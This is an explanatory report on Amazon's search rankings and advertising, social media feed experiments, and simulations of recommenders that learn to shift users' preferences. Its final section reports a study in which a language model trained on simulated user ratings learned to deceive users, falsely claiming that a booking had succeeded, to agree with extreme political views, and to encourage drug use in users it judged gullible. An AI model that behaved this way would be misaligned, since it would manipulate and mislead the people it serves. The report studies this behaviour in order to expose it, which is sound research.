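Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin reported in The Markup in 2021 that Amazon placed its own brands above better-rated products. The same month, Reuters reported, citing company documents, that Amazon had rigged search results in India to promote its brands. Jeffries and Yin's findings fit the later academic work, but shoppers care about more than star ratings, so a lower-rated product in first place does not prove bias.

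Amazon can also use advertising space to promote its own brands. An audit of battery recommendations, *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), found that Amazon's own-label batteries received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored positions and 46 in ordinary ones. The payment for these ads stays within the company, but Amazon gives up what a rival would have paid for the space.

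### Whether shoppers would gain from a neutral ranking

If Amazon's brands rank too high, shoppers should benefit when those brands move down. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested the effect of hiding them entirely. They recruited American shoppers between June and October 2023 and installed a browser extension that hid Amazon's brands from a randomly chosen group. A control group saw the normal site, and a third group had an equal number of random products hidden. Participants filled a wish list with household goods, and one in three of those who finished received an item from it, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

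In categories where Amazon had its own brands, they made up 9% of choices in the control group and 2% in the group whose extension hid them. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery. They didn't search more or spend more time on rival sites. Their choices differed most clearly in the number of reviews, averaging about 19,000, compared with 28,000 in the control group. This could mean that fewer people had tried the substitutes, or that Amazon's brands had gained reviews because Amazon had promoted them.

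The economists then used these choices to build a model of demand. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce the benefit to consumers by 5.5% in the categories studied, with about a tenth of the loss coming from higher prices at other sellers. Keeping the brands but moving them down to the positions their visible features would justify also left consumers slightly worse off in the model, because some shoppers particularly like these products and find them more easily near the top.

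This study is the best evidence against the view that self-preferencing on Amazon hurts shoppers, but it covers only the short run. In its model, sellers can change their prices but can't leave the market or stop developing products, and harm to competition would mostly appear in those decisions. The model also depends on an assumed average sensitivity to price. All the participants shopped on computers, so the study excludes people who mainly use their phones. Andrey Fradkin, one of the economists, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

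Amazon's own brands are a small part of the site. They made up 1.3% of search results in the first study and 2.5% of participants' past purchases in the second, whereas retailers' own brands account for almost 20% of products sold in physical shops. Advertisements take up far more of the search results page.

### Advertisements among the results

In the 2022 browsing data, almost a quarter of the products in searches that included an Amazon brand were sponsored. A coalition of trade unions analysed more than 130,000 results for popular products and reported in a complaint to the FTC that over a quarter were advertisements, according to Axios' *Complaint to FTC* (2021). Advertisements make up only 4.4% of listings in Waldfogel's data, probably because an automated service collected his results and he kept only listings with a direct rank, while the browser extension recorded the targeted advertisements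 that real customers saw.

The position of advertisements matters more than their share of the results. In a desktop example from the FTC's complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, advertisements fill the first four places and a block of recommendations takes the fifth. On a phone, advertisements are often the only results visible without scrolling. HotHardware's *Why A New FTC Complaint Alleges Amazon Is Deceiving You* reports Amazon's statement that its advertisements always carry a clear and prominent "sponsored" label. The label shows shoppers that someone paid for the position, but not which product would otherwise have filled it.

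Amazon argues that advertising corrects a fault in ordinary search. Its early rankings favoured products with many reviews and purchases, which kept newer products out of sight. People searching for phone cables, for example, saw cables that had sold well for years, and advertisements also showed them portable chargers. Advertising is a reasonable answer to this problem, but it makes visibility depend on a seller's ability to pay. One seller quoted by the FTC (2023) said, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

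### The FTC's case over search quality

The FTC and a group of states brought their antitrust case against Amazon in September 2023. Most of it concerns sellers' fees and pricing, but it also accuses Amazon of knowingly making search worse. A less redacted version of the complaint, which GeekWire excerpted that November, alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects". "Defects" was Amazon's internal term for advertisements with little or no relevance to the search. The FTC says that this practice steered shoppers towards more expensive products and that executives acknowledged it caused "harm to consumers". It also alleges that Amazon favours its own products over ones it knows to be better.

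According to Fortune (2023), the FTC claims that the number of advertisements on a mobile search rose fivefold in a year, and that advertising revenue "eclipsed" the revenue Amazon lost by making shopping worse. In terms of the formula, the FTC is saying that Amazon measured how much revenue it lost from a higher k and found that it gained more from advertising. If the documents support this claim, they would show that Amazon knew it was making shopping worse in exchange for advertising revenue.

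Amazon called the claim about defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context". It says that its results mix sponsored and ordinary items based on relevance, reviews, availability, price and delivery speed, and that customers surveyed by the research firm Kantar rate its advertising as the most useful in the world.

Amazon's more recent account of how it selects advertisements gives some support to this defence. Hundreds of thousands of advertisements may compete for a search. Amazon's system discards the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then scores each on relevance and the advertiser's bid. In 2024 about 92% of the winning advertisements did not have the highest bid, and the winning bid was on average about the 128th highest. A system that ranked advertisements by bid alone would not produce those figures. Amazon began testing its current type of relevance model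 in 2014 and was using it throughout the shop by 2019, so advertisements may have improved after the period the FTC's examples describe.

However, these figures compare advertisements only with one another. Even the best of a thousand advertisements may be less useful than the ordinary result it pushes down the page. "Relevance" here also includes a prediction of whether the shopper will engage with the product, which is a proxy for whether the product is a good buy.

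In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that a judge must assume the allegations are true at that stage, and that the FTC would not be able to prove them. Judge John Chun later set the trial for 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). In October 2026 the two sides argued over whether to keep that date, because delays to a separate Californian case threatened the schedule (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). The date still stood on 30 November (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026). The judge will decide the case without a jury.

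### The price of an advertisement

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, alleging that it had deceived its advertisers. Amazon had described its advertising auctions as "second-price" auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. If one seller bids $2.00 for a click and the next bids $1.20, the winner pays $1.21 (ignoring relevance). Sellers can safely bid what a click is worth to them, because they expect to pay less.

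In 2019, according to the FTC, Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", its own estimate of what the ad space was worth. If that estimate is $1.70, the winner in the example pays $1.70. If it is $2.50, the winner pays the full $2.00 bid. The FTC says that Sponsored Products advertisers paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024. It also says that the scheme brought in tens of billions of dollars, and it quotes notes of a discussion between senior executives that called the system a "clever non-transparent way to charge first price". In November, the FTC added an allegation that Amazon had raised some prices by as much as 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

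Amazon replies that reserve prices are common in the industry, that nobody pays more than they bid, and that its campaign tool has described a bid as a maximum since 2018. It says the outdated descriptions remained in little-used material, including three training courses with a total of 1,849 enrolments. It adds that between 2019 and 2024 the average winning bid fell by half, while the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation.

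Amazon cites those last two figures in its defence, but together they imply that the share of their bids that advertisers paid roughly doubled. This fits the FTC's description of how the auction changed. The court has yet to decide the separate question of whether Amazon misled advertisers about the change.

The suit concerns shoppers less directly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said sellers had largely passed the higher costs on to them. Amazon responds that the complaint contains no evidence of higher prices and that the FTC assumed in its damages model that sellers passed on none of these costs. Sellers who pay more per click have a reason to raise prices, but neither side has published a measurement of how much they did.

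### The featured offer in Europe

Many products on Amazon have several sellers, and the site chooses one of them for the "Buy Box", the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. The FTC says that nearly 98% of purchases go through those buttons, so whichever seller Amazon features gets almost all of the sales.

The European Commission investigated whether Amazon favoured its own retail business, and sellers who used its delivery service, when choosing the featured offer. In December 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon and closed the case without finding that the company had broken the law. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally in choosing the featured offer, and to display a second offer when one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. The first commitment lasts five years and the second seven. Both cover Amazon's sites in the European Economic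 Area except Italy, where the national authority had already acted.

Shoppers can compare the second offer for themselves, but only Amazon and those with access to its systems can check for equal treatment. Both commitments concern only sellers of the same product. The ranking of Amazon's batteries against another brand's falls under the Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

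In 2024 Amazon introduced Rufus, a shopping assistant that answers questions about products, compares them and suggests what to buy. Later that year Amazon told advertisers that their ads could appear in Rufus, and that the assistant might write text to go with them, based on the conversation. A seller can therefore pay to advertise in Rufus without writing, or necessarily seeing, the text shoppers read about its product.

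Much less is known about how Amazon chooses these products than about how it chooses search advertisements. In 2026 Amazon published a detailed defence of its auctions that explains relevance scores, bids and reserve prices but does not mention the assistant. The defence leaves open how much a bid affects which products the assistant shows, and whether payment can also affect the wording of its answers.

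Ursu's hotel results may not carry over to AI shopping assistants. Once Expedia's users opened a hotel's page, they judged the hotel for themselves, and its position in the search results stopped mattering. An assistant can also influence that judgement by explaining why a product suits the shopper. Researchers have since tested this difference with a chatbot that sells books.

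## The X feed and its effect on political opinion

A feed's effect on political opinions is harder to measure than a shop ranking's effect on sales, because opinions tend to move slowly and a feed is only one influence among many. In very large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, researchers changed what people saw but detected no change in their opinions. An experiment on X in 2023 did find a change, but only among people who switched the algorithm on.

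### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Seventeen academics ran the 2020 experiments with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some participants kept the usual algorithmic feed and others got a chronological one, with the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the lead author's university. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, covering the election and the seven weeks after it.

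*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that with a chronological feed on Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but untrustworthy content rose, and people spent less time on both Facebook and Instagram. Yet people with the chronological feed did not differ significantly from those with the algorithmic feed in their positions on issues, political knowledge, turnout or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

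Other experiments in the project changed the feed in different ways and also found no effect on attitudes:

- Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but they were no less polarised.
- Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. None of eight attitude measures changed.
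- *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports a cut of about 70% in content from such sources, with no measurable effect even on people who had previously seen a lot of it.

Several things could explain these results. Three months may be too short, and people's minds are hard to change during a bitter presidential election. Posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed may only slightly change the political information someone gets. The participants' friends also kept their algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends read and shared.

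Meta's involvement is another reason to interpret the studies with care. The company could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous. But he concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

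### Meta's emergency changes

The comparison with the usual algorithm also had a problem, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes, although they altered what its control group saw.

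Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithmic feed had 59.1% as much. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed (59.1% / 0.76), a reduction of about 22% instead of 41%.

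This is only a rough guide, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. The public also doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024) reports that the study's researchers stand by their results and had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

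The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation more than it weakens the finding on attitudes. The chronological feed would have looked better if it had been compared with the ordinary algorithm, and it might have had a benefit that the experiment missed. But the experiment that cut untrustworthy content by 70% did not change attitudes either, so exposure to misinformation is unlikely to fully explain the lack of change.

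### Switching X's algorithm on

All these experiments took something away from people who had used an algorithmic feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, moving people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that includes posts from strangers, and "Following", a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers could therefore pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation.

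The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey. Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206, or 24%, the chronological one. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people who had started on the same feed and were assigned to stay on it.

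The table gives the results for users who began on the chronological feed, except in the last column, which shows the effect of switching the algorithm off for users who began with it on.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
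| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The row on Republican priorities, which included inflation, immigration and crime, is an average score, while the other rows are counts of people. The question about Donald Trump was about the criminal investigations then under way. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

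The confidence intervals are wide, so the true shift in opinion about Zelensky could be less than two points or as much as 13. Testing many questions also makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary) in a conservative direction. This is a small effect by the usual conventions of social science, but chance alone would produce one at least this large only about four times in a thousand.

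Switching the algorithm on did not change party identification or increase affective polarisation, and the combined estimate for those two outcomes was almost exactly zero. Party loyalty takes years to form, whereas many people had probably given little thought to a new criminal investigation. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to firmly establish a difference between the groups.

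### Why switching it off changed little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. It shows people posts from accounts they don't already follow, including those of political activists, and they follow some of them. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they stop getting the algorithm's suggestions but still see posts from the accounts they followed because of it.

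To test this, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each of a user's two feeds, and had a language model label them. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed most in the kinds of account they showed. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

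People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than among people who had kept the chronological setting. Those who switched the algorithm off kept following mostly the same accounts. This persistence could also explain the Meta results, since Facebook users had likewise spent years choosing friends, pages and groups with an algorithm's help.

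The survey averages also support the idea somewhat. Among long-term users of the algorithm who stayed on it, 23.4% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable and 41.0% held anti-Zelensky views. After seven weeks, the new users of the algorithm had reached almost the same levels, at 25.2% and 40.9%.

The figures for followed accounts fit less well. Only 9.8% of the long-term algorithm users followed a conservative account, compared with 11.7% of people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks. If follows build up and persist, the long-term users should have the higher percentage. However, the two groups differ in other ways. Data on follows also exist for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, so the 3.7-point increase amounts to about ten people. The shift in opinion on Zelensky was also twice as large as the increase in the share of people following a conservative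 account. The posts that the algorithm inserted during the seven weeks therefore probably caused much of the change in opinion, and the new follows may have helped it last.

Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely are a useful comparison, because leaving also removes the posts of accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold set in advance.

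### Who the result applies to

The effect on opinion comes entirely from the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so these people had deliberately switched away from it. They were on average a year and a half older than the other participants, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. Random assignment makes the comparison within this group fair, but the group is not typical of X's users.

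Gauthier and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. The results held when they reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who had turned the algorithm off because they dislike being influenced might be more or less easily persuaded than others when they have to turn it back on.

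The study included only people who were already active on X, as Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). New users might respond like the people who switched the algorithm on, because the default exposes them to it for the first time. A similar experiment with people opening their first account would test this better.

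The fieldwork also dates from the summer of 2023, and X has since changed its algorithm. According to X's published code, the algorithm now relies on a large neural network, and in 2026 a former head of product described a recent change to how it treats replies. The results are good evidence that a feed can shift political opinions within two months, but it would take a new experiment to find out whether X's current feed does so, and in which direction.

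### What users said they wanted

Gauthier and colleagues measured the algorithm's effect on opinions but did not ask users whether they wanted the posts it selected. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users this question in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person all the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

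Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side. Judgments of the tweets' content by the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

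Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm on. On politics, then, users' revealed preference for the algorithm's choices conflicted with their stated preference. Users also reported feeling happier after reading the tweets the algorithm selected, by 0.12 SD.

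Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. For each user, they gave each of roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one the algorithm produced.

It achieved this mostly by showing fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards opponents. A person who asks for a calmer feed may therefore still see insults aimed at their opponents, while seeing less of what those opponents say. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably without an increase in tweets from the user's own side. This suggests that a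 platform could combine users' wishes with a separate rule against hostility.

The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had already chosen half of them. Civil tweets from opponents may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to pick. A real platform has far more posts to choose from, and the people who write them would also adapt to the new ranking, as publishers did after Facebook's 2018 change.

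Participants in this study reported how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, whereas the Meta experiments measured general attitudes weeks or months later. Both results can be right if the irritation fades quickly, but it may not always fade. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarisation by using a browser extension to reorder posts on X.

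### Replies that work against users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, suggests one reason why the posts users engage with differ from those they say they want. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and recorded both of their feeds. The participants also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and protecting nature. A language model then identified the values that each post expressed.

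For each user, the researchers compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that equals 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. But users' values had a correlation of −0.15 with the values that made a post from those accounts more likely to appear in "For you". The algorithm was selecting posts from those accounts that expressed values the users cared about less.

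The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm favoured posts about security, tradition and conforming to rules over posts about caring for others. Supporters of both parties thought the feed suited their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues looked for a cause in what users did over the next 24 hours:

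| Type of engagement | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Although replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of an angry reply outweighs a 25% chance of a like. Each angry reply also leads the system to predict more of them, so the user may see more posts of the kind that provoked it.

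This explanation is plausible but unproven. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) are replies, which is very few for a comparison between parties. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the cause directly. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the gap between the parties might arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats respond differently to posts they dislike. Epstein also warned that a feed matched closely to people's values could become an echo chamber, a side effect much like the one Milli and colleagues found.

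X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied publicly. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that staff knew angry replies led people to see more provocative posts. X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts. Bier said this had cut provocative posts by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for that figure. His public response supports the researchers' explanation of how the feed worked in 2024.

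### Whether the tilt was deliberate

None of these studies establishes that anyone at X set out to favour conservatives. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, and he endorsed Trump about a year after it began. But an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift in opinion may be a by-product of ranking by engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative.

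Some details of the feeds fit this account better than they fit a simple rule favouring conservatives. The algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side most strongly, so Democrats saw more liberal activists. It also raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. That increase could come from an intention to spread conservative views or from a system that had learned which posts Democrats argue with.

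It is also unproven that the feed favours conservative posts only as a by-product of ranking by engagement. X could have favoured certain accounts or topics while leaving the rest of the ranking to engagement, and the feed might have looked much the same from outside. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need X's engagement predictions for each post, so that they could compare conservative and liberal posts with equal predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, predicted engagement could not explain the difference.

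## Simulations in which a system learns to change its users

The X experiment showed that a feed can change people's opinions, but not whether X's system had learned to change them because doing so increased engagement. Researchers have studied that possibility mainly in simulations, where they can see a user's preferences directly and rerun the same simulated user with a different recommender.

Suppose a service can show someone two kinds of video. Kind A yields 0.5 units of engagement every time. Kind B yields 0.2 the first time, but it changes the user's taste and yields 0.9 every time after that.

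| Steps counted | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

A system that looks only one step ahead picks A, while one that looks two or more steps ahead picks B. The second system only has to discover that engagement is higher after it has shown B, and it needs no concept of a preference. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over many steps, is designed to make such discoveries. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove more generally that if a change in the user is permanent and the changed user yields a higher average reward, a system that maximises total reward over a long enough period will make the change, whether or not the user would have agreed to it.

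### Polarising users to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this behaviour "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define a system as exploiting tampering if it recommends different items from those it would have learned to recommend had recommendations not affected preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each one raises the user's chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to 75%. The system's only inputs are its past recommendations and the resulting clicks.

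With left-wing users, the system learned to begin with left-wing and centrist posts, which helped it identify the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. For the second half of the session, it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click. It did the same in reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, the content they already liked.

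Polarising the user can increase total expected clicks despite an initial loss. Each right-wing post shown to the strong left user loses 0.3 expected clicks (0.4 − 0.1), while each left-wing post shown after full polarisation gains 0.35 (0.75 − 0.4). Even if polarising the user took 16 posts, the 4.9 clicks gained over the remaining 14 would exceed the 4.8 lost.

A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It showed random posts for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the most clicks per post. Training still repeatedly led to the polarising strategy, so a firm might never find a safer option that earns nearly as much reward.

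The result depends on the assumption that opposing views polarise people. Some research supports this, but the 2020 experiment that cut like-minded posts on Facebook by a third found no change in attitudes. The simulation shows that a system can find and exploit such a weakness if users have it.

### Forecasting the change and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), propose that before releasing a new recommender, firms forecast how it would change its users. The team had outlined the idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021).

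In their simulation, each user's preferences and each item are represented as directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users see a list and usually choose an item close to their taste. Their preferences then drift towards whatever they expect the service to satisfy most easily, although their existing tastes limit this drift. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, which gave the recommender an incentive to move people there.

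The forecasting method has access only to the lists that users saw and the items they chose:

1. A neural network learns from 7,500 past sequences, each ten choices long, to estimate a user's current preferences. Training rewards estimates that predict the next choice well.
2. The new recommender produces a list for a simulated user, and the network predicts what the user would choose.
3. The program adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process, which gives a range of possible future preferences.

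The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but it still performed well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so a forecast needs something to be compared with. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences that people would develop if the service showed them random items, and call these changes "natural preference shifts". They then train the recommender on a new objective:

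score = engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

Suppose a service has turned a gardening enthusiast into a fan of celebrity gossip. A gossip video scores high on the first term but low on the other two, so the system gains less from changing the user. The table gives the results over a simulated session, calculated with the true preferences.

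| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with items that would not have interested users before the system changed their preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would agree. In 2020, for example, Facebook was unwilling to launch a fix that materially reduced its engagement measure.

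A real firm would have to train and judge its recommender using estimates of users' preferences. The penalty still worked when the researchers did this, and the estimates ranked the systems correctly. However, the estimates gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between two recommenders than for measuring how much harm either one does.

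The penalty also discourages welcome changes, such as a new interest in opera. A random feed is a poor stand-in for having no recommender, since people would then search for things themselves or ask their friends.

### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

A firm could instead train the system only on the next click, but the incentive to change users can return when the firm chooses between trained versions. Suppose two versions both maximise the next click, but one happens to show more B videos. If the firm tests both for three months and keeps the one with better retention, it keeps the version that changed its users, because the test rewards a long-term effect that neither version was trained to produce.

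Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a simple game. At each step a program either defects or cooperates, and if it cooperates it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Always cooperating averages half a point more per step than always defecting (0 versus −0.5), but a program trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary programs trained this way did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs cooperated, especially in large groups.

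One learning method cooperated in three of five runs even without this selection. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it wrongly attributed points earned by its earlier cooperation to its current cooperation. Setting a short horizon in the code therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

In a simulated news service, selecting the most accurate programs made users' interests change faster and further. It also made the mix of users change faster, because predictions improve when unpredictable people leave. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between copies of the simulation so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but failed in the news service.

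Judging a system over a longer period can also protect users. Facebook's and YouTube's long tests revealed drawbacks of low-quality content that shorter tests had missed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly model clickbait as increasing engagement now and reducing trust later. In their model, a system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it. But they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A firm that wants to know whether its recommender is changing people has to measure that change directly.

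### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Assistants can learn to exploit their users too. In 2024, before OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained model from Meta to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. The study had four settings:

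| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

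The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. The advice setting most resembles the recommender simulations, because users who try the harmful activity enjoy it and then rate the model more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. In the other settings, the model mostly exploits what users already want or cannot check.

Most people seeking therapy would probably not reward encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore reran that setting with only 2% of users rewarding it, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. If a model can tell the two groups apart, it can exploit the few without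 losing reward from the rest.

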